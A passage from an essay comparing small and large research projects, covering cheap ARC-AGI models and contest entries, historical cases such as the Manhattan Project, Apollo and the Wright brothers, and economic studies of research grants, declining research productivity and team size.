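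Others have since made small models cheaper or better. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes training a small transformer in an hour and a half on one gaming card. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports results for a 75-million-parameter network that took a little over four hours on one H100. Gains have been much smaller on the harder puzzles. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, improved on TRM by 5.4 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1 but only 0.5 on ARC-AGI-2.

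Frontier models have improved far more. Claude Opus 5 scored above 90 per cent on both sets in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

| Model | Computing cost of one training run | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vakde's transformer | $0.67 | 44% | 7% |
| TRM | about $580 | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Cognizant's model | about $8 | 76% | 17% |
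| Claude Opus 5 | not published | 97.5% | 90.4% |

The three small models' scores come from the public versions of the tests, whose answers anyone can look up, while official scores come from hidden puzzles. The first and third scores are the developers' own claims.

Leading AI models are now also tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with no stated rules or goals. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 per cent in September 2026. Running that test cost $26,000, about 45 times as much as training TRM.

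Contest teams have come much closer to the frontier than the tiny models have. The ARC Prize contest requires programs to run offline, so entrants cannot query a company's model during the test. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won in December with 91.25 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 24.03 per cent for the previous year's winner. Three other teams passed 85 per cent. Chen's score is close to Opus 5's, but it came five months later and on different hidden puzzles.

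Offline programs can still depend on other people's spending. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) attribute the winning scores of 2024 and 2025 to a method that further trains an existing model on each new puzzle. Somebody has to pay for the original model, even if the team can download it for free.

### One person on top of three companies

Johan Land, an independent researcher, briefly had the best verified score on ARC-AGI-2. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports that his system scored 72.9 per cent in February 2026, when the best single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, had 54.2 per cent. He developed the system over several months, using AI tools to help design and program it.

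Land's system uses models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to attempt each puzzle up to 29 times. Some attempts use text, some use pictures of the grids and others involve writing a program. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the attempts, including the reasoning, and each picks the two most convincing answers. Taking the most common answer works badly on the hardest puzzles because the models tend to make the same mistake. On one of these puzzles, 20 attempts gave one of two wrong answers and only one attempt gave the right answer, but the GPT-5.2 judges chose it.

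This was a new and useful way to choose between answers, but Land relied on other people's spending to produce them. In a run on public puzzles, at least one attempt was right for 144 of the 167 test grids, and the system solved 128. When every attempt was wrong, the judges almost never found the right answer, though they once combined parts of several wrong answers into a right one.

The small budget limited the research as well as the result. The official test cost $38.99 per puzzle, or about $4,700 for 120 puzzles, and a full public run cost about $2,400. Land could not afford to repeat the run with each part removed in turn, so he had to estimate each part's contribution from a single run. He also expected better models to narrow his lead, and within six months Opus 5 had passed his score without using his method.

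Another small group, the start-up Poetiq, got a similar boost from a commercial model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. According to Chollet and colleagues, Poetiq raised the model's score from 31 to 54 per cent by having it check and revise its answers, which increased the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. People with little money can evidently get more out of a frontier model than its developer does, at least for a few months. But they need the developer's permission, which a company with something close to AGI might refuse.

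### Do large budgets crowd out other ideas?

Chollet said in a 2024 interview that large language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He thought AI had progressed faster around 2015, with perhaps a thousandth as many researchers, because those researchers explored more directions. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has complained that money for basic research is hard to find, though he is famous enough to get it himself. If they are right, the boom in language models may have delayed AGI by drawing people away from the ideas AGI needs.

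The usual reply is that the boom has increased funding for every kind of AI research. Large developers such as Google DeepMind still publish on many subjects, and a researcher with a promising idea can now approach many more rich companies and investors. Reuters reported in 2024 that Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $1 billion before it had a product. But Sutskever is at least as famous as Sutton, so his success is weak evidence of an unknown researcher's chances.

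Both sides can be right. Suppose the field once spent $1 billion a year, half of it on ideas unrelated to language models, and now spends $100 billion, with 1 per cent for those ideas. Their share has fallen, but their funding has doubled from $500 million to $1 billion. If competition has meanwhile tripled researchers' pay, the larger sum pays for a third fewer researchers. Nobody has good figures for any of these quantities, so both the size and the direction of the effect are uncertain.

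Crowding out probably does the most harm to ideas that are moderately expensive to test. A researcher can test something like TRM for a few hundred dollars whatever investors think of it, and paper submissions to the ARC Prize rose from 47 in 2024 to 90 in 2025. An idea that needs a $50 million experiment is harder to test, because universities can't afford it and inside a company it has to compete with a language model that already earns money.

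Language models have also done better on Chollet's own puzzles than his complaint would suggest. Chollet and colleagues compare reasoning models with the invention of the transformer, though they still think AGI needs new ideas, such as a way to separate reasoning from knowledge. So the money spent on language models paid for at least one discovery of the kind he feared it would prevent.

### The failures nobody counts

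AlexNet is famous because it worked, while projects that fail usually go unrecorded. The 2025 ARC Prize is a rare case in which the failures were counted. Chollet and colleagues report that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, and only three teams scored above 10 per cent. If each team put in work worth $10,000, the contest used about $15 million of people's time to produce its winner, so the winner's own costs would greatly understate what the result took.

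Suppose 10,000 small AI projects cost $1 million each and ten of them make a breakthrough, while 20 large projects cost $1 billion each and five succeed. A list of famous breakthroughs would contain twice as many small projects as large ones, even though only 0.1 per cent of small projects succeeded, compared with 25 per cent of large ones. The small projects would also have cost less per breakthrough, $1 billion compared with $4 billion.

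Large failures are easier to find, because governments have to account for spending $1 billion and historians write books about how it was spent. Companies can hide their failures better, so outsiders do not know how many of OpenAI's experiments and unreleased models failed.

Small failures usually become known only when something good comes out of them. Cognizant's researchers originally wanted to guide an evolutionary search towards the right answers, and they built their small transformer only to supply the search with candidates. Guiding the search did not work as well as they had hoped.

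## Large and small projects in other technologies

The United States spent about $2.2 billion on the atomic bomb, while the Wright brothers spent about $1,000 inventing the aeroplane. Much of that two-million-fold difference comes from what each team already knew when it started and what it still had to buy.

### The bomb and the Moon

Physicists already understood how a bomb could work when the Manhattan Project began to receive large sums in 1942. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, calculated that a bomb made of uranium-235 could be small enough for an aircraft to carry. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942, the same month President Roosevelt gave final approval to build the bomb.

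The main remaining problem was fuel. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest, so separating it required enormous factories. According to the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, more than 80 per cent of the money went to the uranium plants at Oak Ridge and the plutonium plants at Hanford. The Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, received about 4 per cent.

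The planners badly underestimated the cost of the bomb, even though the physics was largely settled. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, a fifteenth of the final cost. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project* describes a later guess of $400 million, a fifth of the final cost. A project with a fixed budget of $400 million would have run out of money before its factories were finished. Congressional leaders instead agreed in 1944 to pay whatever the War Department asked.

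The large budget also helped the project recover from mistakes. Nobody knew which fuel would be easier to produce, so the government paid for both. In 1944 researchers at Los Alamos found that plutonium from the Hanford reactors would start to explode too early in the simple gun-type bomb they had planned. They switched to a harder design, which squeezes the plutonium with explosives, and tested it successfully in July 1945. With less money, the project might have had to choose one fuel and one design at the start.

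Apollo also began with most of the basic science in place. Engineers could calculate the route to the Moon from Newton's laws, and rockets had been reaching orbit since 1957. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* reports that NASA had considered a crewed landing as early as 1959, so it could answer quickly when President Kennedy asked in April 1961 whether the United States could beat the Soviet Union to the Moon. Engineers still had to build a far larger rocket, keep astronauts alive for more than a week and learn to join two spacecraft in orbit.

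Estimates of Apollo's cost differ because some leave out buildings and staff. The Congressional Research Service uses NASA's figure of $19.4 billion for 1960 to 1973. Dreier, in *A new accounting for Apollo*, added facilities, overheads and some early rocket work and reached $25.8 billion. The Planetary Society converts this to about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. The Congressional Research Service puts Apollo's peak at 0.4 per cent of US output, the same as the Manhattan Project's. Dreier's yearly figures imply nearly 0.5 per cent for Apollo in 1964, when US output was about $660 billion.

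Spending on Apollo peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. The Planetary Society attributes part of Apollo's success to this early funding, because space projects that start with too little money leave hard problems unsolved and end up costing more. But heavy spending did not guarantee success. The Soviet Union knew the same physics and also spent a lot, yet all four launches of its N1 Moon rocket failed between 1969 and 1972.

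Returning to the Moon looks cheaper than reaching it the first time, though slower. In *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, Dreier (2026) puts Apollo's cost up to its first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars. Artemis, NASA's current programme, should have spent about $105 billion by its own first landing, counting from 2017.

### The Wright brothers and Samuel Langley

Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, seemed much more likely to build the first aeroplane than Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle shop in Ohio. In 1896 his unpiloted models made several successful flights, one of nearly 4,700 feet. According to the Linda Hall Library, he believed he could soon build one that carried a pilot if he had enough resources.

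The National Park Service's *Wilbur and Orville* reports that the War Department paid Langley $50,000, and that Orville later put the cost of inventing the aeroplane at about $1,000. *Winning Without Subsidies* (Grinder and Cooper, 2017) cites the historian David McCullough's estimate that Langley spent 70 times as much as the Wrights in total. These figures leave out the brothers' own labour. If each of them put in two years of work worth $1,000 a year, their total cost was about $5,000, still a fourteenth of Langley's.

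Langley's money bought an excellent engine. His Aerodrome weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot, roughly the same as the Wrights' Flyer, but it had 52 horsepower and the Flyer had 12. He had scaled it up from a model that flew without a pilot, and this created a structural problem. If an aircraft's dimensions are all multiplied by four, with the same design and materials, its wing area rises 16-fold and its weight 64-fold, so each square foot of wing has to carry four times as much. The Aerodrome crashed into the Potomac River in October and December 1903, and later engineering tests suggest that its wings twisted under the load.

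The Wrights thought the main unsolved problem was control. They learned to balance their machine from side to side by twisting the wings, which gave one side more lift than the other. When their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they expected from published tables, they built a small wind tunnel and tested up to 200 model wings. They used the measurements to design better wings, and their 1902 glider had a movable rudder that made turns safe. They flew it hundreds of times before they built a powered airplane.

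The Wright brothers could learn from hundreds of cheap flights, while Langley had two expensive launches of his full-size machine. On 17 December 1903, nine days after Langley's second crash, the Wrights' best flight lasted 59 seconds.

Langley's assistant blamed the failures on launch accidents. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Glenn Curtiss, a rival of the Wrights, rebuilt the Aerodrome more than a decade later and got it to fly "in a manner of speaking". With its original engine, it stayed up for no more than five seconds at a time. Even with a stronger engine, its pilots could turn it by only a few degrees, so Langley would still have had to work out how to control it.

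The Wrights also benefited from their rival's work. The historian Tom Crouch told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Langley's model flights helped convince them that human flight was possible. The Wrights succeeded first, but by 1914 European manufacturers with military customers were building better aircraft.

### Two cheaper latecomers

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, aimed to read the three billion letters of human DNA. Biologists had discovered the structure of DNA in 1953 and developed a practical way to read it by 1977. Most of the remaining work was doing this on a huge scale and cutting the cost per letter. Levin and Maas estimate that the project cost about $400 million a year in 2020 dollars, or roughly $5.2 billion in total.

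In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter founded Celera, a company that planned to read the genome in three years for $200 million to $300 million. The public project first divided the DNA into large pieces whose positions it knew, then read each piece. Celera broke the whole genome into millions of small fragments and used computers to join them where they overlapped. The two groups announced their drafts together in June 2000.

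Celera needed less money partly because the public project released its data for anyone to use. Celera reported in *Science* in 2001 that its own fragments covered the genome 5.1 times over on average, and that it added enough public data to cover it another 2.9 times. If fragments fall at random, the share of the genome they miss is about e^(−c), where c is the average coverage. Raising c from 5.1 to 8.0 reduces that share from 0.6 per cent, or about 18 million letters, to 0.03 per cent, or about one million. The real gaps were harder to predict because DNA contains many repeated stretches that are difficult to fit together.

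Leaders of the public project argued in 2002 that Celera's result was therefore not an independent test of its method. Celera's researchers disagreed and defended the method. Either way, Celera's experience shows that a new method can help a smaller project catch up. It does not show that a company could have read the genome for $300 million if nobody else had been working on it. Celera also struggled to sell access to its database against free public data, and later released its own data to the public.

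SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket is stronger evidence that what an established organisation spends can be a poor guide to the minimum cost. In 2011 NASA used a cost model based on its past projects to estimate that developing the same rocket would have cost it about $4 billion with its traditional methods and $1.7 billion with a more commercial approach. SpaceX had spent about $300 million on Falcon 9 and $90 million on its smaller predecessor, Falcon 1, and NASA checked these figures.

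SpaceX developed Falcon 1 and Falcon 9 for about a tenth of what NASA would have spent by traditional methods. It made many parts itself, used nearly the same engine on both stages and employed far fewer people. The comparison excludes the much larger sum SpaceX later spent on making Falcon 9 reusable. SpaceX also drew on half a century of publicly funded rocket research, and NASA gave it development money and a $1.6 billion delivery contract before Falcon 9 had flown.

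SpaceX nearly failed. The first three launches of Falcon 1 failed, and Musk has said the company then had money for only one more. The fourth launch succeeded in 2008.

### Where sudden jumps came from

People can easily pick famous cases to suit an argument. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, note that people who want to copy America's wartime research often invoke the Manhattan Project, although the government's wartime research office developed a wide range of technologies and medical treatments. AI Impacts, a research group on the future of AI, provides a larger and more systematic collection of cases in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020).

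AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it was. Suppose a record of 600 units has been rising by 2 units a year, and five years later an invention raises it to 800. At the earlier rate, reaching 800 would have taken 100 years instead of 5, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if it was clearly out of line with the earlier trend.

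Ten events produced large, robust jumps, and 12 of the 38 trends contained at least one. AI Impacts treats this result as only a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump, because its researchers deliberately looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped. They searched for examples, asked other people for suggestions, and then chose measures for which they could find data.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes all ten events but rarely gives their cost. The sponsors still give a rough idea of which projects were small:

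| Event | What jumped | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Egyptian state |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | Shipping company |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of short messages | Company with naval help |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of short messages | Companies and investors |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | German military |
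| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | Two airmen in a modified bomber |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | Public authority |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | US government |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | Soviet government |
| YBCO superconductor, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | University researchers |

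Only the superconductor clearly came from a small project, which needed laboratory equipment but no factory. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, and for decades they had worked only at extremely low temperatures. In 1986 two IBM researchers found an unexpected kind of superconductor, a ceramic, that worked at about 30 kelvin, near the limit that theory was thought to allow. The next year university groups in Texas and Alabama found a related material, YBCO, that worked above 90 kelvin.

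The 1919 flight is a doubtful second example of a small project. John Alcock and Arthur Brown were two men competing for a newspaper's prize, but they flew a bomber that a large manufacturer had developed for the First World War. So one or two of the ten projects were small. This count does not give a success rate for large or small projects, because it does not include failures.

The choice of measures also favours large projects. Records for the biggest ship or the longest bridge usually go to builders who can afford a lot of steel. The Wrights' first flight isn't on the list, because the study's airspeed records begin in 1903 and there was no earlier trend to break. A breakthrough that opens a new field can therefore be left out, while the Paris Gun, which had little military value, counts as a large jump.

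Jumps often came at the start of a period of faster progress. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the discovery of YBCO, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, compared with 0.41 before. A small team that discovers a new direction may soon have many larger teams following it.

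### When money works best

Most of these cases fit the pattern that Levin and Maas described, in which money works best once people know the principle and mainly have to build things:

| Project | Cost at the time | What people knew at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $2.2 billion | How a chain reaction could power a bomb | Bomb in 1945 |
| Apollo | $25.8 billion | How to reach orbit | Moon landing in 1969 |
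| Langley's Aerodrome | about $70,000 | How to fly models, but not how to control a piloted machine | Two crashes |
| Wright Flyer | about $1,000, plus labour | How to glide, but not how to turn safely | Flight in 1903 |
| Celera | $200 million to $300 million planned | How to read DNA | Draft genome in 2000 |
| Falcon 9 | about $390 million, including Falcon 1 | How to build orbital rockets | Orbit in 2010 |

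The cost of each attempt explains much of the pattern. If an attempt costs c and has a probability q of success, a project with budget B can make B/c attempts. Its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)^(B/c)

if the attempts are independent. Suppose q is 1 per cent. A team with $100,000 that makes $1,000 attempts can try 100 times and has a 63 per cent chance. A team with $1 million that makes $50,000 attempts can try only 20 times and has an 18 per cent chance, despite having ten times the money. But if every attempt costs $1 billion, neither team can try even once.

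The Wright brothers could test their ideas fairly cheaply, while separating uranium in 1942 was very expensive. AGI research could involve both kinds of work, with cheap tests of new ideas followed by very expensive training runs. People also learn from each attempt, so the chance of success should rise from one to the next, which favours whoever can try most often.

Nuclear fusion doesn't fit the pattern well. Physicists fused hydrogen nuclei in a laboratory in 1934, and the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Governments have since spent decades and many billions of dollars trying to control the reaction, but nobody has built a fusion power plant. Levin and Maas put the construction cost of ITER, an international experimental reactor in France, at just under $2 billion a year for 12 years, or nearly $24 billion. ITER will not supply electricity even if it works, and in 2024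 its managers postponed the main fuel experiments to 2039.

In 2022 a fusion reaction at a US laboratory released 3.15 megajoules of energy, more than the 2.05 megajoules that lasers had delivered to the fuel. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the reaction released energy equal to about 1 per cent of the electricity they used.

One explanation for why there are still no fusion power plants is that governments never spent enough. In 1976 US energy officials drew up several plans for fusion, and the most expensive aimed for a demonstration reactor around 1990. Spending later fell below the level at which they expected never to build one. The other explanation is that building a reactor takes more than knowing how nuclei fuse. Engineers also have to confine a gas at more than 100 million degrees, and turbulence in the gas has repeatedly made this harder than they expected.

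The second explanation shows that the pattern is easy to fit to outcomes in hindsight. After a success, people can conclude that the principle was known at the start, and after a failure they can find something that had not been understood. To use the pattern for forecasting, they need a test they can apply beforehand, such as whether there is a small working version and good evidence of how its performance improves with size. Langley had a working model, but he did not know how to control a larger machine with a pilot. Language models have a measured relationship between training compute and prediction error, but nobody knows what level of error, if any, would amount to AGI.

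America's attempt to make fuel from coal and other domestic sources fits the pattern even less well than fusion. Germany had already shown that the chemistry worked by running aircraft on fuel made from coal during the Second World War. After the oil crises of the 1970s, the US government set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support large plants that private companies thought too risky. The programme ended in 1986, and the Congressional Research Service attributes its end to lower energy prices, environmental problems, weak political support and poor administration.

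The government was also paying for many other kinds of energy research. According to Congressional Research Service figures, it spent about $7 billion a year on energy technology between 1975 and 1980 in 2008 dollars, the same as Apollo's yearly average. But the programme had several competing goals, and private customers had to want the results. The government was the customer for the bomb and the Moon landing, so neither had to compete on price, but synthetic fuel had to compete with oil, whose price had fallen markedly by 1986.

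## Statistical evidence on research spending and breakthroughs

Famous projects such as Apollo are too few to show how strongly funding usually affects results, so economists have also followed thousands of ordinary grants to see what they produced.

### Why a simple correlation misleads

Well-funded research could produce more discoveries than poorly funded research even if money made no difference. Suppose a funding agency receives 1,000 proposals and can tell which 200 are the most promising. With or without a grant, each of those 200 has a 20 per cent chance of success, and each of the other 800 has a 5 per cent chance. If the agency funds the 200, the funded projects will succeed about four times as often as the rejected ones.

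The bias can also make funding look less useful than it is. Governments spend more on research into diseases that are killing more people, and some of those diseases are hard to treat. Success also attracts money, as it did for OpenAI. To measure the effect of funding, economists need to compare research projects that were equally promising at the start but received different amounts by luck.

They also have to choose whether to measure the amount of research, the number of breakthroughs, or the chance that a given project makes the breakthrough. More money might increase one of these without increasing the others. If the five equally matched developers in the earlier example all spent more, they would do more research, but none of them would improve its odds of making the breakthrough.

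### Grants decided partly by luck

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, identified an element of chance in how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds research. Committees of scientists score applications in their own speciality, such as cell signalling. Each NIH institute, such as the National Cancer Institute, then funds applications in order of their rank within their committee until its money runs out. Near the cut-off, whether an application is funded depends partly on which other applications its committee happened to receive.

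In an example from Azoulay and colleagues' paper, two fields of cancer research each have five grant applications near the funding cut-off. Each application is for $2 million, and the average scores are the same in both fields. One field wins two grants, worth $4 million, and the other wins three, worth $6 million. The researchers tested whether companies later took out more patents related to the luckier fields.

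A study of 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005 grouped them into 14,085 combinations of disease, scientific field and year. It estimated that an extra $10 million led to 2.7 more company patents, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to 5.3. A simple comparison of funding and patents gives 4.5, which would overstate the effect by about 70 per cent if 2.7 is right.

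At these rates, a 10 per cent increase in a field's funding raises the number of related patents by 4.4 per cent. The rise is less than proportional partly because of diminishing returns, and partly because companies would have taken out some of the patents without NIH help. For patents that directly cite NIH-funded work, the rise is 7.2 per cent.

Few of the patents were breakthroughs. About 43 per cent of the grants produced research cited by a patent, but even after 20 years fewer than 5 per cent had produced research cited by a patent on an approved drug. About half of the additional patents were for a different disease from the one the grant targeted. A government can benefit from useful results in any field, but a company that wants AGI gains much less from an unexpected discovery in another field.

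*Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs* (Howell, 2019) covers much smaller sums. The department's competitions for small firms average 11 applicants and 1.7 awards each. Officials rank the applicants without knowing how many will win. A firm just above the cut-off should therefore be about as good as one just below it, and a later difference between them is probably due to the grant.

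Howell used data on more than 4,500 firms that applied for grants between 1995 and 2013. A first grant of up to $150,000 raised a firm's later patents, weighted by how often other patents cited them, by about 250 per cent. A grant also raised a firm's employment by about 19 per cent and its revenue by about 15 per cent. An earlier version of the research, Howell (2014), *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, reported that an award raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital from 10 per cent to 19 per cent.

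Winners could then apply for a second grant of up to $1 million, which roughly doubled their citation-weighted patents. Taking the averages in Howell's data at face value, the first grant produced about 20 citation-weighted patents per $100,000 and the second only about 2. Each competition for the second grant had too few applicants for the cut-off method, so Howell used a simpler method, which probably made that grant look better than it was. But some of the tenfold difference may come from who applied. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* reports that almost 40 per cent of first-round winners did not try for the second grant, and that Howell found signs that weaker firms were more likely to apply.

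The benefit of a grant also shrank by about 20 per cent with each earlier award a firm had won. It was largest for young firms and firms with few or no patents.

Similar studies in Europe have had mixed results. Slides for *The causal effects of R&D grants* note that Raffaello Bronzini and Eleonora Iachini found no overall effect in one part of Italy, though they did find that small firms there invested more. In *The effects of R&D grants*, Santoleri reports large benefits from a European Union programme for small firms. Applicants who received an official mark of quality from that programme but no money did no better afterwards, so the money itself seems to have helped the winners.

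Clancy's *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* points out that single programmes may be unusual. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) therefore covers the whole US economy from 1948 to 2021. It classifies every major change in the research money Congress gave to five agencies, including NASA and the NIH, to isolate changes that were largely unexpected and unrelated to other causes of growth.

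When such a change in civilian research funding raised the government's stock of research capital by 1 per cent, business productivity eventually rose by about 0.2 per cent. The effect became clear only after 8 to 15 years. Some of this gain was indirect, because state and local governments also built more schools, universities and roads. Fieldhouse and Mertens put the direct effect at about 0.11 per cent.

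Government research capital averaged 6.6 per cent of GDP, so 1 per cent more of it costs 0.066 per cent of GDP. If that adds 0.11 per cent to output, each dollar brings in about $1.67 a year, which is a very high return. Fieldhouse and Mertens' own estimates range from 140 to 210 per cent a year, down from 150 to 300 per cent in an earlier version of the paper. But the benefits are spread across the economy, and a developer that paid for the research would keep only a fraction of them.

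Fieldhouse and Mertens found little evidence that defence research raised productivity within 15 years, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect. Defence budgets pay for more product development and less basic research, and secrecy often stops other people from using the results. The effect of research spending evidently depends on the kind of work it funds.

### Falling returns over time

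Money may also buy less as a field matures. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divided growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) found that keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the time of the study as it had in the early 1970s. It estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of highly educated workers. Research productivity in chips fell by 6.8 per cent a year, so the industry had to double its research effort about every ten years to keep progress steady.

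Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields and at similar rates for cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85 per cent of the firms they studied. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, which implies a 41-fold fall in research productivity.

These results depend on measuring progress in percentages. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises output by a fixed proportion, and they acknowledge that a more accurate title would be about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Twenty doublings in 40 years multiply the number of transistors on a chip by about a million. A researcher at the end of that period added about 58,000 times as many transistors to a chip as one at the beginning. The percentage is the better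 measure if each doubling is worth about the same to users.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the interpretation for the wider economy. Using 45 years of patent records covering all US firms, they found that patents per unit of research input rose and that the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth stayed fairly steady. The part of growth not explained by patents declined instead. An earlier version of the paper also found little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patents. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell.

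Patents are a poor measure of ideas, though, because a company can protect one invention with a single patent or a dozen. More patents per researcher could mean that researchers have more ideas or that lawyers file more applications for each one. The criticism also doesn't much affect the result for chips, which is based on a count of transistors.

The decline is even steeper in drug research. Scannell reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell about 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, halving every nine years.

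Drug approvals stayed at about 20 to 30 a year while spending rose, and have roughly doubled since 2010. Spending per drug has therefore fallen a little, but many of the newer drugs treat rare diseases, so each helps fewer patients.

Scannell doubts that a shortage of ideas caused the decline. Old drugs become cheap when their patents expire, so a new drug sells only if it is much better. This pushes companies towards diseases that have resisted treatment for decades, such as advanced Alzheimer's. For many of these diseases, researchers lack a laboratory test that reliably predicts what will work in people.

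A test that predicts which drugs will work can matter more than money. Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible drugs work. A test that passes half of them at random sends 500 drugs to human trials. Only 5 of those work, so a company needs 100 trials for each success. Testing ten times as many drugs finds more successes but still takes 100 trials for each. A test that passes 9 of the 10 good drugs and only 5 per cent of the bad ones reduces this to between 6 and 7 trials.

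Scannell argues that companies spend too little on better tests because competitors can use the findings without paying for them. In 2018, about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials, and nearly everyone involved considered the laboratory models used to choose them inadequate. An industry can spend heavily for many years without fixing the problem that most limits its progress. A small project that fixes that problem could achieve more than a large one that runs more trials.

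Because returns to research decline over time, a small team with a fixed budget will fall behind in an established line of work, such as making denser chips, where each step takes more people than the last. Its prospects are better if it finds a new line of work that has had little research.

### Large grants and large teams

In *Big Science vs. Little Science* (2013), University of Ottawa ecologists Jean-Michel Fortin and David Currie compared Canadian researchers with large and small grants in three fields of science. They measured each researcher's impact by number of papers, citations, and citations to their most-cited paper. Researchers with larger grants had somewhat more impact, but less per dollar. Those whose grants grew did not predictably achieve more, and those with extra money from a second government agency did no better than those without it.

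If impact rises with the square root of funding, four $100,000 grants have twice the total impact of one $400,000 grant. Fortin and Currie recommended that governments fund a greater variety of researchers instead of concentrating money on a few.

The study's comparison is a correlation, so it could misstate the effect of funding in either direction. If better researchers get larger grants, even the weak relationship it found overstates how much money helps. But large grants may also go to people whose experiments are expensive, which would make money look less useful than it is. The typical grant in the study was only tens of thousands of dollars a year, so the results are weak evidence about projects that cannot begin without expensive equipment.

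Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans studied team size in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), using more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They wanted to separate work that opens a new direction from work that develops an existing one. To do this, they used an index based on what later papers cite:

disruption = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

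where A is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and C the number that cite only its references. The idea is that a disruptive paper makes people stop citing the work that came before it. The index runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose ten later papers cite a given paper, its references or both. If six cite only the paper, two cite both and two cite only its references, the score is (6 − 2) / 10, or 0.4. If two cite only the paper and six cite both, the score is (2 − 6) / 10, or −0.4.

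Disruption fell steadily as teams grew from one person to 50, dropping by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. A single author was as likely as a team of five to write one of the most cited papers, but 72 per cent more likely to write one of the most disruptive. The pattern remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers that the same person wrote in teams of different sizes.

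An important paper can score low on disruption. In 1995, Wolfgang Ketterle's group at MIT published a paper on creating a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that physicists had predicted 70 years earlier. Ketterle shared a Nobel Prize for the work, but Wu and colleagues gave the paper a score of −0.58 because people who cite it usually also cite the earlier theory. If someone built AGI by improving known methods, the papers describing it might score low too. Team size is also only a rough measure of funding, since three astronomers may use a billion-dollar telescope.

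Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli later argued in the *Journal of Informetrics* (2025) that the index itself is flawed because longer reference lists lower scores. In the example with a score of 0.4, if three of the six papers that cited only the original had room to cite one of its references too, the score would become (3 − 5) / 10, or −0.2, although the original paper hadn't changed. After adjusting for such changes, Petersen and colleagues found that the negative effect of team size was very small, and that it became positive for teams of eight or more.

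Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) found another problem with the index when they criticized research that used it to measure trends over time. If a database is missing a paper's reference list, no later paper can appear to cite both the paper and its references, so the paper gets the highest possible score. This could also distort comparisons of team size, because older papers tend to have fewer authors and less complete records.

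Small teams may still be better at opening new directions, but the evidence for this is weaker than the 2019 results suggested.

### One large project against a hundred small ones

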